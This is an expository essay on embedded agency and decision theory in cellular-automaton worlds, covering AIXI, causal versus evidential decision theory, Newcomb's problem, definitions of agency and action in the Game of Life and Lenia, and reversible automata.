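# Embedded agents and decision theory in worlds with no well-defined causal direction

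## What does it mean for an agent to live inside a computational world?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. People, animals and computers are all made of the same matter as their surroundings and obey the same laws, and their decisions are events like any others. Textbook theories of rational choice, however, usually place the agent outside the world, receiving information from it and acting on it. Computational worlds, toy universes whose complete physics fits in a few lines, are a good place to study embedded agents because unknown physics cannot be the source of any difficulty. Decision theory, the formal study of which option an agent should choose, normally assumes that an act comes before its effects, but the laws of a computational world need not distinguish causes from effects.

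### A world of cells

The usual example of such a world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update in steps by the same local rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines one by four parts: a lattice of cells, a finite set of states, a neighbourhood for each cell, and a function that determines a cell's next state from the current states in its neighbourhood. No cell depends directly on anything outside its neighbourhood, so there is no action at a distance. John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton, with 29 states per cell, while looking for a system that could copy itself. The best-known one is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970 and which has two states per cell.

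In Life every cell of a square grid is either alive or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it. The whole physics is this:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive.
- In every other case the cell is dead at the next step.

A blinker is three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid. The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle touch all three live cells, so they come alive, and no other dead cell touches more than two. The result is a vertical row of three. By the same reasoning, the next step brings back the horizontal row, and the pattern alternates for ever. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears in the same shape after four steps, one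 cell further along a diagonal. The shape moves across the grid, but the cells stay where they are.

The state of all cells at one step is a slice, and the complete record of every cell at every step is a world history. The blinker's history alternates between two slices. The slices of a history can be stacked into a block, with time as the vertical direction. The Life rule is then a condition on the block that requires each cell to have the state the rule assigns to it, given the three-by-three patch of cells one layer below. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, point out that the patch grows with the time span, so a cell's state two steps later depends on a five-by-five patch. Influence in Life therefore travels at most one cell per step.

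Something like an agent could, in principle, exist in Life. Conway and two co-authors proved in 1982 that patterns in Life can store data, carry signals and act as logic gates, which is everything a general-purpose computer needs. Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) out of Life cells. Some enormous pattern in Life can therefore observe, weigh up and choose in any way a program can. Because Life can run any program, no general procedure can tell, for every starting slice, whether the pattern will eventually die out.

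### Outside the world and inside it

The most exact picture of an agent outside its world is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, the agent sends out an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every program that could be producing the replies. It gives a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it drops any program whose output disagrees with the record so far. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward through the final step, which it calculates by averaging over the possible replies and assuming that it will pick the best action at every later step.

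All of this requires the world to be a function that takes an action and returns a result. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He presses buttons and the game returns pixels, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing without having to think about himself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, just as nothing in a video game can rewire the player.

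Demski and Garrabrant's survey describes an embedded agent, Emmy, who is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clearly defined input or output channels. In the Game of Life, an agent would be a large pattern of cells, and a glider that ran into it might deliver a signal or damage its memory. The same rule governs both events, and no cell is labeled as an input. It is also debatable which cells count as the agent's, and whether Emmy controls one body or two, because a world much larger than the agent may contain a second copy of it doing the same thing at the same time.

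AIXI compares complete hypotheses about its world, but an agent that is a small part of its world doesn't have enough memory to store even one of them in full detail. Lewandowski and colleagues consider worlds that, like Life, are both local and able to run any program. In such a world, the environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it, so making the agent bigger does not help. The agent might well know the laws, since the Life rule takes very little memory to store, but it could not store the whole slice. It therefore cannot rely on ordinary Bayesian learning, which starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth and eliminates the ones that fail.

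AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation exactly, but a program can at least approximate every environment AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem that arises when the environment contains a second agent running AIXI. That environment lies outside the class that the first AIXI considers, so the proofs that AIXI does well no longer cover it. An embedded agent such as Emmy consists of the same cells as everything else in its world. Other parts of the world can damage it, copy it or predict it, and it can alter itself.

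The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, treating both as products of the same laws. Wyeth and Hutter tried this, under the name "joint AIXI", with mixed results. They proved that even in a very simple environment, which just echoes each action back, the agent's predictor never reliably learns the echo for some sequences of actions. Those sequences are chosen adversarially, though, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. A technical correction to the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments.

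None of this touches what seems to me the deepest of Emmy's troubles.

The agent will take exactly one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world like any other. To choose, she has to compare that action with others she never takes, so she needs an account of what would have happened if she had taken them.

### Causal graphs and the do() operation

The standard account uses causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with a gas grill. Its variables include the gas knob (0 for off up to 3 for high), the igniter, the flame and the state of the meat, and each dependent variable has an equation:

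- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The equations define a directed graph, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. The usual theory requires this graph to be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The variables can therefore always be listed so that every cause comes before its effects, which makes a causal order part of the model from the outset.

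Now suppose that the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, written do(Flame = 1), is to replace its equation with "Flame = 1", so that it no longer depends on its causes, and solve again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because nothing upstream of the flame has changed. Observing a low flame, by contrast, gives information about its causes. Someone who saw one and knew that the igniter was pressed would conclude that the gas was low.

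### Two ways to value an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over exactly this. Let w range over the complete ways things might turn out, and let U(w) be how good each of them is for the agent. The two values of an act a are:

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

CDT: V(a) = Σ P(w | do(a)) × U(w)

The first is essentially the formula Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, which Armendt restates in a paper on causal decision theory. It treats the act as evidence, while the second treats it as an intervention. Older versions of CDT don't use graphs. Robert Stalnaker, and later Allan Gibbard and William Harper, used the probability that an outcome would occur if the agent were to do a. David Lewis averaged over complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts.

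An example from the encyclopedia's entry on causal models favours CDT. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not, so EDT values eating one at about −12 and going without at about −2.4. CDT uses the probability under an intervention, which is 0.26 either way, so it values eating the banana at −4.2 and going without at −5.2. EDT therefore recommends going without, which looks like a mistake because Cheryl would be giving up a harmless pleasure only to avoid bad news.

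Many people have the opposite intuition about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

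| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose, and utility is measured in dollars. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

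Under CDT, the prediction is in the past, so intervening on the choice cannot change it. If p is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one-boxers argue that people who reason their way end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Some causal theorists add that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer beforehand, even though taking one box is irrational at the time of choosing. Philosophers were still divided in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 39 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

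### What both formulas take for granted

One-boxers and two-boxers agree that in Newcomb's problem the prediction comes first, then the choice, then the money. If the world is a grid of cells, we have to explain where that order comes from.

The Arbital article *Causal decision theories* describes CDT's method in physical terms as imagining the universe at the moment of the act, changing only the act, and running the laws forwards. The same method can be applied to the blinker. If the middle cell is made dead at a step when the blinker is horizontal, the other two cells have no live neighbours, so both die. No dead cell has three live neighbours, so none comes alive, and the grid is empty from the next step on. By this method, the effect of killing the middle cell is apparently an empty grid.

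But the altered history breaks the Life rule, which turns the vertical blinker in the previous slice into a whole horizontal one, without a hole. Lewis accepted that suppositions of this kind need a minor "miracle". The recipe puts the miracle just before the act, keeps everything earlier as it was and works out everything later afresh. One could instead keep everything later as it was, put the miracle just after the act, and look for a past that leads to the altered slice. A decent reason to prefer the recipe in Life is that every slice has exactly one successor but may have many predecessors or none. This reason doesn't apply in a reversible automaton, where every slice also has exactly one predecessor. In a world with time loops, there may be no slice from which to run the laws forwards.

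More refined versions of CDT have the same problem. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment judges an option by the possible worlds where the agent takes it and all facts that the decision does not causally affect are as they actually are. To apply this test, one must already know which facts the decision causally affects.

EDT's formula contains no do(), but it still contains an act, and the usual idea of an act is itself causal. In AIXI, the kth action is a function of earlier observations and helps to produce later ones. Without that order, there are only groups of cells whose states are correlated with those of earlier and later cells, and nothing yet makes one group the agent's choice and another its evidence. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an embedded agent may be able to work out what it will do. The actions it rules out then have probability zero, so conditioning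 on them makes P(w | a) zero divided by zero. An agent in a grid therefore needs a way to identify which events are its acts and what depends on them before it can use either formula, and the rules of its world may not provide one.

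## How can an agent, its actions and its observations be picked out in a grid of cells?

The first slice of a Life history and the rule together determine every later slice. Suppose a huge pattern in the grid runs a chess program and moves its knight. The move follows from the slice before, which follows from the slice before that, and at no step is the outcome still open. Biehl and Polani start from this difficulty in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017). Philosophers usually distinguish actions from other events by the fact that somebody makes actions happen, but in a cellular automaton nobody can make anything happen beyond what the rule produces.

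The main proposals get around this problem by comparing histories. In a single history the state of every cell is fixed, but the same rule allows a different history for every starting slice, and the way those histories vary may distinguish an agent from a rock. The proposals differ in which histories they compare.

### Control from a small corner

In 2021, Alex Flint posed what he calls the control question, about a Life grid 10^30 cells on each side. A designer sets the cells of one square in the top-left corner, 10^20 cells on each side, or one part in 10^20 of the total area. The remaining cells are randomly live or dead, and the designer doesn't see them first. Can the designer choose the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps? An influence moving one cell per step can cross the grid in about 10^30 steps, so there is plenty of time.

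Taken literally, the answer is no, for uninteresting reasons. Some slices have no predecessor, so no history leads to them. There are also only 2^(10^40) ways to fill the corner, against 2^(10^60) possible slices, so most exact targets are out of reach. Flint therefore asks only for a close resemblance to a simple picture. One reader raised another objection, that the rest of the grid might be empty except for a copy of the designer's pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. Because Life's rule is the same in every direction, every later slice would then look the same upside down, so none could look like a smiley face. Flint then changed the question to require success for at least 99 per cent of the random fillings.

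The question is hard because things built in Life are extremely fragile. Switching off almost any live cell in one of the Life computers will break it. A pattern that could survive random surroundings and also reshape them would seem to need to detect what is around it and respond. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, cognition and action that people would recognise as AI-like. Exploding stars also affect large regions, so he requires the pattern to be able to produce any simple shape, not just one.

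If the hypothesis is true, influence could serve as a definition of agency. One could check how much of the final slice depends on a pattern without first finding the pattern's inputs and outputs. A glider gun (a pattern that keeps emitting gliders) and a chair would both fail this test. Flint accepts that trees and bacteria also tend to start small and reshape their surroundings, and he sees no fundamental difference here between them and humans.

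Life hobbyists took up the practical side. A random field quickly settles into "ash", a litter of small patterns that stay still or oscillate, and the main problem is clearing it away. One hobbyist fired gliders at the ash slowly, along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more debris than it made, but the results were disappointing. Later experiments, up to October 2021, made a workable cleaning machine look much more likely, though nobody had proved that one exists. Rival agents hiding in the ash are a lesser concern. A given pattern of n cells appears at a given place with probability 2^(−n), so a random grid of 10^60 cells should contain any particular pattern of up to about 199 cells, roughly a square 14 cells wide, which is too small to hold anything clever.

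Such a machine would settle the control question and count against the AI hypothesis. Ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a single fixed routine could clear the entire grid. Running the routine would take very little intelligence, even though designing it might take a great deal. Several of Flint's readers therefore concluded that the winning pattern would be closer to a bundle of programmed responses than to a mind. This objection seems right for random fillings of Life. It is weaker in a world whose debris no designer could anticipate, because the pattern would have to discover what the debris was like.

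### Swapping a pattern into new surroundings

Flint's question concerns one enormous pattern. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Krakovna and Kumar, defines two related concepts that apply to small patterns. It starts from the idea of an optimizing system, which comes from an earlier essay by Flint. An optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls back after a push, but a satellite is not, because a push leaves it in a different orbit.

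In their set-up the agent is a finite pattern p and its surroundings are a slice c. A mask marks out a hole in c, by default the live cells of p plus a margin of one cell, and p goes into the hole. The result, written c(p), is an ordinary slice from which the Life rule can run. This gives an exact meaning to the question of what a pattern would do somewhere else, which otherwise has none in a deterministic world. A property P is a set of slices, and a history achieves P if at least one of its slices is in the set. The definitions are then:

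- **Robustness:** p is robust for P within a set of surroundings C if, for every c in C, the history that starts from c(p) achieves P.
- **Retargetability:** p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is one set of surroundings C such that, for each goal P, some small change to p gives a pattern that is robust for P within C.

The standard example of robustness is the eater, a small motionless pattern that destroys gliders that run into it and then recovers its shape. Let C contain every slice that has an eater-shaped hole and is otherwise empty except for gliders heading for the hole, and let P contain only the slice with the eater alone on an empty grid. The eater is robust for P within C, and the largest set of surroundings for which this is true is its basin of attraction. A glider gun is retargetable, because turning it through a quarter or a half turn sends its gliders into a different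 quadrant of the grid. A Turing machine built from Life cells is also retargetable, because changing the few cells that hold its input will make it produce a different output.

The Turing machine also illustrates what Krakovna and Kumar suspect is a general conflict between making a pattern easy to retarget and making it robust. If a small change to a pattern gives it a new goal, a stray glider might make that change.

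All disturbances here come from inside the world. To test how p responds to a collision at step 50, one puts a glider into c at the right distance to reach p at that step. The swap happens in the first slice and both histories obey the Life rule throughout, so there is no need for the "miracle" that Lewis's account of suppositions required.

Krakovna and Kumar don't settle how to measure a "small" change or a "large" set of surroundings, though they list several candidates, including the number of cells and the length of the shortest description. They first counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, since a few scattered live cells on it soon die out. They had to withdraw this example because every finite pattern recovers from scattered cells placed far enough away, so every finite pattern in Life would count as an optimizing system by the same standard.

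A further limitation, which matters more for decision theory, is that the mask applies only to the first slice, and after that nothing keeps track of which cells belong to p. This is harmless for an eater, which stays in place, but it would be a problem for the "mobile eater" that Krakovna and Kumar imagine walking around in search of patterns to consume. Robustness depends on where a pattern's history ends up, and its definition does not identify anything along the way as an act or an observation.

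### Actions without free variables

Biehl and Polani define actions and observations in terms of spatiotemporal patterns. A spatiotemporal pattern specifies the states of particular cells at particular time steps. A glider's whole history is one such pattern, even though the glider occupies different cells at different steps. An entity-set is a list of the spatiotemporal patterns that count as entities. They leave the choice of list to a separate criterion, such as whether a pattern maintains its own organisation.

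An entity in this sense already includes everything it will ever do, so it contains no free variable for a decision to set. They therefore look for a second entity to compare it with. Entity x performs an action at step t if there is an entity y such that:

1. y occurs in a different possible world history;
2. x and y occupy the same cells at step t;
3. every other cell is in the same state at step t in both histories;
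4. x and y differ at step t + 1.

Biehl and Polani's definition reflects the idea that people tend to call an event an action when its source is hidden from them or too complicated to follow. Sunrises are predictable, so nobody calls them actions. In the definition, everything outside the entity is identical in the two histories at step t. No outside observer could therefore tell at that step which of the two futures is coming, and an observer that had noticed an earlier difference must have lost all trace of it. In a deterministic automaton, the difference at t + 1 must then come from the entity's own cells. The rule still fixes each history completely, but the event counts as an action because the same surroundings also fit another history in which the entity continues differently.

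Perception, conversely, is defined by how the surroundings affect the entity. Entities that share the same past up to step t fall into groups according to what they look like at t + 1. Two states of the surroundings belong to the same perception if each group is equally probable under both. For the probabilities to add up, two entities with the same past must never both occur in one history, a condition Biehl and Polani call non-interpenetration.

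A single Life cell can illustrate both definitions. The entity-set contains the cell's four possible records over the first two steps: live then live, live then dead, dead then live, and dead then dead. The only other cells that affect it are its eight neighbours, which can be filled in 256 ways.

| Live neighbours | Ways to arrange them | A live cell becomes | A dead cell becomes | Does the cell act? |
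|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 28 | live | dead | yes |
| Three | 56 | live | live | no |
| Any other number | 172 | dead | dead | no |

With two live neighbours, the surroundings are the same and the next states differ, so each record is an action and the other is its alternative. With three live neighbours, the cell will be alive next whether it was alive or dead before, so it takes no action. A live cell has two perceptions, one covering the 84 arrangements with two or three live neighbours and the other covering the remaining 172. A dead cell also has two, one covering the 56 arrangements with three live neighbours and the other covering the remaining 200, so unlike a live cell it can tell two live neighbours from three.

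Biehl and Polani do not claim that acting and perceiving are enough to make something an agent. They also expect an agent to have goals, which they leave to future work. But their definition of action is itself broad. Suppose a three-by-three patch holds a blinker and the rest of the grid is empty. The blinker is horizontal at step t in one history and vertical in another. The surroundings are the same in both, and the patches differ again at the next step, so the blinker performs an action every time it flips. Now suppose the patch instead holds a two-by-two block, which never changes. The block does not act if the entity-set contains only blocks, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the set also contains blinkers, the block acts at every step by staying the same.

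The definition therefore depends heavily on the entity-set but does not supply it. Biehl and Polani also expect a sensible entity-set to exclude cells that change at random, since such cells would satisfy the four conditions in an automaton with an element of chance.

In the usual model of an agent, a memory M and an environment E influence each other, and M is always the same set of variables. Biehl and Polani proved that, by their definition, the agent in this model performs actions at step t exactly when H(M at t + 1 | E at t) is greater than zero. H is entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about M at t + 1 once E at t is known. For example, if a cell with two live neighbours is equally likely to be live or dead, the entropy is one bit. Earlier work had proposed this quantity as a measure of non-heteronomy, which means not being determined by one's environment.

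### How much do the surroundings leave open?

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024) reach the same row of the table by a different method in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They used all 512 states of a cell and its neighbours to calculate how uncertain the cell's next state is, given only its neighbours' states. With two live neighbours, the uncertainty is one bit, the maximum for a cell with two states. In every other case it is zero. They call this uncertainty under-determination and regard it as a precondition for agency, because a system has nothing to decide if its surroundings fully determine what it does next.

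They then tried larger patterns, including the blinker, the block and two of the shapes a glider passes through. For each pattern they simulated every possible filling of the surrounding cells, from 2^20 to 2^24 depending on the pattern (roughly one million to 17 million), and recorded which familiar pattern, if any, was there one step later. For each transition they looked for fillings in which some other pattern in the same place would have turned into something different.

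The glider's transitions rarely allowed an alternative. When it passes from the first of its two shapes to the second, only 32 of 32,800 cases offered one, which amounts to 0.011 bits of uncertainty. The opposite transition had 0.065 bits. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands also calculated the uncertainty that remains when the pattern is known but its surroundings are not. The surroundings predicted what would happen next better than the pattern did in every case except the change from an L-shaped pattern of live cells to a blinker.

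They don't suggest that the L shape chooses to become a blinker, and they complain that Life's dynamics are too restrictive for this kind of study. The revised version, *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), treats self-determination as necessary for agency but not sufficient. A system is self-determining if it influences its next state more than its surroundings do. The counts may also be unrepresentative, because they give every filling equal weight, while a Life grid left to itself soon becomes sparse ash, in which crowded fillings are rare. A pattern could have more or less slack among the surroundings it would actually meet.

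### A search for robust agents

All of these measurements start from patterns that people had already found, and most of those patterns break easily. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for tougher ones. They count a pattern as a sensorimotor agent if it forms its own body, holds it together, and behaves functionally when it interacts with its environment.

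Hamon and colleagues used Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. A Lenia cell can be on, off or anything in between, and at each step its value changes by an amount that depends on a weighted sum over its neighbourhood. They used two layers of cells. One holds obstacles, made by hand, that keep matter out. The other starts with no agent in it, and anything that forms there can detect an obstacle only by running into it, so its one sense is something like touch.

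The search adjusts the starting pattern and also the rule of the second layer. It proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a target position, usually a little further away than any earlier pattern has reached.
2. Start from the rule and the starting pattern of an earlier attempt.
3. Run the world for 50 steps and measure how far the final slice is from a disk centred on the target.
4. Change the rule and the starting pattern slightly in whichever direction reduces that error, and repeat.
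5. Store the result and pick a new target.

The left half of the grid is clear, and the right half contains randomly placed obstacles. Early targets require only movement, and later ones require the pattern to get through the obstacles intact. Afterwards, a filter discards patterns that vanish, explode, break up or stay put over a run longer than the training runs. Hamon and colleagues' 2024 preprint compares ten runs of this search with a random search that had the same number of simulations. In the preprint, a moving pattern counts as a sensorimotor agent if it survives more than 95 per cent of the obstacle tests.

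| | Search with targets | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns above the 95 per cent threshold | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten runs produced at least one sensorimotor agent. Somewhat surprisingly, the table also shows that two-thirds of the moving patterns from the random search passed the threshold, compared with just over half of those from the search with targets. Thirty patterns are too few to conclude much, but the hard part seems to be finding a pattern that moves and lasts at all. However, Hamon and colleagues report that the patterns from their own search were faster among obstacles.

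The ten best patterns then went through 45 further tests, each repeated ten times, under conditions that were absent from training. They nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, but fast-moving obstacles or enough random noise destroyed many of them. In one group of tests, at each step a random selection of cells did not update. The patterns moved a little more slowly and otherwise behaved as before, so they do not depend on all the cells updating together.

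This is good evidence that agent-like things can form in a grid with no agent built in, but weaker evidence about how to pick them out. The experimenters put obstacles in one layer and potential agents in the other, so the hardest boundary was in place before the search began. They also let the search alter the physics, whereas the rule in Life is fixed. There may be no neutral way to draw the boundary. Hamon and colleagues cite an argument by Abel and co-authors that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a prior choice about what is inside the system and what is outside. Other approaches avoid drawing a boundary around cells, either by identifying the agent with a computation wherever it runs or, in Cartesian frames, by describing the agent through the options it has.

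### Worlds built for testing

Life can represent any decision problem in principle, but writing one out cell by cell would be extremely laborious. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* describes two worlds in which such problems are easier to set up. Botworld 1.0 is a cellular automaton made for studying embedded agents. Its designers encoded standard problems from game theory in it, including the prisoner's dilemma, but it is fairly complex. Core War is an older and simpler game in which short programs share one block of computer memory, each written to make the others crash. A program in Core War is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, since every instruction sits in a memory slot that other programs can overwrite.

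*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a variation on Core War. Memory is a circular tape, and an agent is a pointer that moves along it and carries out the instructions it finds. The agent has no input channels and observes only through conditional jumps, which are instructions such as "if the value here is zero, continue from over there". Some slots on the tape contain money, and whoever puts an agent in the world wants it to collect as much as possible. The same agent should cope with many problems, including Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

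Newcomb's problem needs a reliable predictor, and the plan for one is sketchy. Like any embedded agent, a predictor on the tape is too small to model its whole world. The proposed predictor instead finds the agent on the tape, copies it, and runs the copy in isolation to see what it does. It also needs protection from the agent, perhaps memory that only it can write to, or ten turns for each of the agent's. How it could run the copy safely without getting caught in an endless loop remains unsolved. One suggestion is to keep the predictor outside the world entirely.

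Another objection to the proposal is that each agent starts at a marked place on the tape, so the designer has again drawn the boundary in advance. One reply is that other programs could copy the agent's code and use it before the agent starts. The agent would then have to work out how many copies of it exist and which one has the money. A reader added that using money reintroduces the boundary, because someone has to decide which agent has a coin, and suggested giving agents goals about the state of the world instead.

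### Running the definitions backwards

Every proposal here assumes that later slices follow from earlier ones. The memory tape assumes the most, since its instructions run one at a time in a strict order. In Lenia, the search measures success at the last step and adjusts the first step accordingly. The other definitions look more neutral, and applying them to a reversible automaton would test how neutral they are.

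Robustness works poorly as a criterion in reversible automata. An eater alone on an empty grid doesn't change, so that slice is one of its own predecessors. In a reversible automaton it would be the only one, and no other slice could ever turn into it. An eater can return to exactly the same slice after swallowing a glider only because Life destroys information, in this case all trace of the glider. A robust pattern in a reversible world would need a looser target that leaves room somewhere on the grid for the remains.

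In Flint's control question, the designer also cannot succeed without some guarantee about the surroundings, for instance that they are mostly empty. Once the designer has set the corner, there are 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways to fill the rest of the grid, and in a reversible automaton each would lead to a different final slice. Far too few slices closely resemble a given smiley face for 99 per cent of these fillings to produce one.

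The measurements on single cells are also lopsided, but for a different reason. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands calculated that a cell that is alive now has a 33 per cent chance of being alive at the next step and a 60 per cent chance of having been alive at the previous one. Both figures assume that all 512 arrangements were equally likely at the earlier step. That assumption is natural if you think of the past as given and the future as following from it, but it puts a direction into the numbers before the rule is applied.

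Biehl and Polani's definition of action holds up best without a causal direction. Their framework has a direction, because each cell's probabilities depend on the step before, but the definition's four conditions refer only to which histories are possible and which cells match. If one replaces t + 1 with t − 1 in the last condition, the blinker still qualifies, because it alternates between horizontal and vertical and so had the other orientation a step ago. Under the reversed definition, it acts on its past just as it acts on its future under the original.

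## When does a cellular automaton have a direction of cause and effect?

Suppose a Life grid is empty at step 10. At step 9 it may also have been empty, or it may have held one live cell, or a thousand scattered far apart, which died because they had no live neighbours. The empty grid contains no record of which of these slices came before it. Life has a direction in the plainest sense because its rule determines the future of every slice but not its past. If the order of the slices were reversed, no law would determine whether an empty grid was followed by another empty grid or by a single live cell.

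### Slices with no past

If two slices on a finite grid share a successor, there are fewer successors than slices, so some slice has no predecessor. Such a slice is called a Garden of Eden state because it can occur only at the start of a history. On an infinite grid, the two slices must also differ in only finitely many cells for this conclusion to follow. Edward Moore proved this result in 1962, and John Myhill proved the converse a year later (Toffoli and Margolus, 1990, *Invertible Cellular Automata*).

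*Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity* (Kapytka, 2026) states the combined theorem in terms of "twins", two finite patterns that one could swap anywhere in the grid without changing any later slice. An automaton has Garden of Eden states exactly when it has twins. In Life, an empty five-by-five patch and the same patch with one live cell at its centre are twins. In both cases the centre cell and its eight neighbours are dead at the next step, because the lone live cell dies and none of its neighbours touches another live cell.

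A rough count shows why twins lead to Garden of Eden states. Take a large square made of n × n such patches. Each patch has 2^25 possible fillings, but two of them are interchangeable, so at most (2^25 − 1)^(n²) fillings of the square can lead to different outcomes. They determine the next state of every cell except those in the outermost ring, which leaves (5n − 2)² cells with 2^((5n − 2)²) possible outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, the twins reduce the number of fillings in proportion to the square's area, while excluding the ring reduces the number of outcomes only roughly in proportion to its side. Once n passes about 465 million, there are more possible outcomes than fillings, so some outcome has no predecessor. That square is enormous, but R. Banks had shown by 1971, a year after Life appeared, that the game has Garden of Eden states.

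A harder problem was to find a slice that has a predecessor but no grandpredecessor. In 1972, Conway offered $50 for a solution. Nobody found one until 2016, when a ConwayLife forum user called mtve found slices that can be traced back exactly one, two and three steps. Salo and Törmä (2022) proved in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* that for every number n there is a slice that can be traced back exactly n steps.

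Their proof uses a pattern six cells wide and three high, which they repeat across the whole grid and call *köynnös*, Finnish for "vine". Every live cell in it has three live neighbours and every dead cell has four, so it never changes. A computer search established that no other slice turns into it. Salo and Törmä also showed that any finite blemish in the vine spreads left and right by one column per step. If one cell of the vine is changed and Life runs for n steps, the resulting blemish is at most 2n + 1 columns wide. Each step back in time must narrow it by one column on each side, so a slice n + 1 steps back would have no room for a blemish and would have to be the perfect vine. No such slice exists, because the perfect vine only turns into itself. A finite patch of the result is enough to rule out a slice n + 1 steps back, and for n = 1 the patch measures 73 by 71 cells.

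Another of their patterns contains a finite patch that can only come from itself. Any slice with this patch must have had it in the same place one step earlier, if there was an earlier step. If the patch is there at step 1,000, it has been there since step 0, so no collision of gliders could have built it. This complicates the idea that Life runs one way. A later event can fix an earlier one, although under Life's rule a whole slice does not determine the one before it.

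### Worlds that run equally well backwards

Reversible automata, in which every slice has exactly one predecessor, are rare. Toffoli and Margolus report that in 1971 Patt searched one-dimensional rules with two states. He found only trivial cases among rules that depend on two or three adjacent cells, and only eight reversible rules among the 65,536 that depend on four. All eight are variants of one rule, in which a cell flips if the cell to its left is 0 and the two to its right are 1 and 0. These flips don't change which cells meet this condition, so applying the rule again flips the same cells back.

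For years people suspected that reversible worlds were too simple to contain a computer, until Toffoli proved otherwise in 1976. Edward Fredkin then found an easy way to make them. One frame from a film of a flying bullet does not show where the bullet is going, but two frames do, and swapping the frames gives its path in reverse. Fredkin's method takes any automaton, with any rule F, and adds a dependence on the previous slice:

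next slice = F(current slice) − previous slice

The subtraction is done cell by cell and wraps round, so the result is always an allowed state. Rearranging the equation gives the previous slice as F(current slice) − next slice, which is the same rule with past and future exchanged. Even Life, which constantly destroys information, becomes reversible when used as F. However, it now takes two consecutive slices, rather than one, to determine the future.

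It can be impossible to tell from a rule whether its world is reversible. Daniel Richardson proved that the inverse of a reversible automaton is always another cellular automaton, but his proof does not give a method for finding it. A procedure exists for deciding whether any given one-dimensional rule is reversible, but Jarkko Kari proved that none exists for two-dimensional rules.

Toffoli and Margolus warn against confusing reversibility with the stronger property of time symmetry. Moreira and Gajardo (2010), in *Time-Symmetric Cellular Automata*, call a rule F time-symmetric if there is a recoding H such that

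F⁻¹ = H ∘ F ∘ H

H must itself be a cellular automaton rule, and applying it twice must change nothing. To go back one step, one applies H to the slice, runs the ordinary rule forwards one step, and applies H again. Newtonian mechanics works the same way, with H reversing every momentum and leaving the positions unchanged. In Fredkin's automata, H swaps the two slices.

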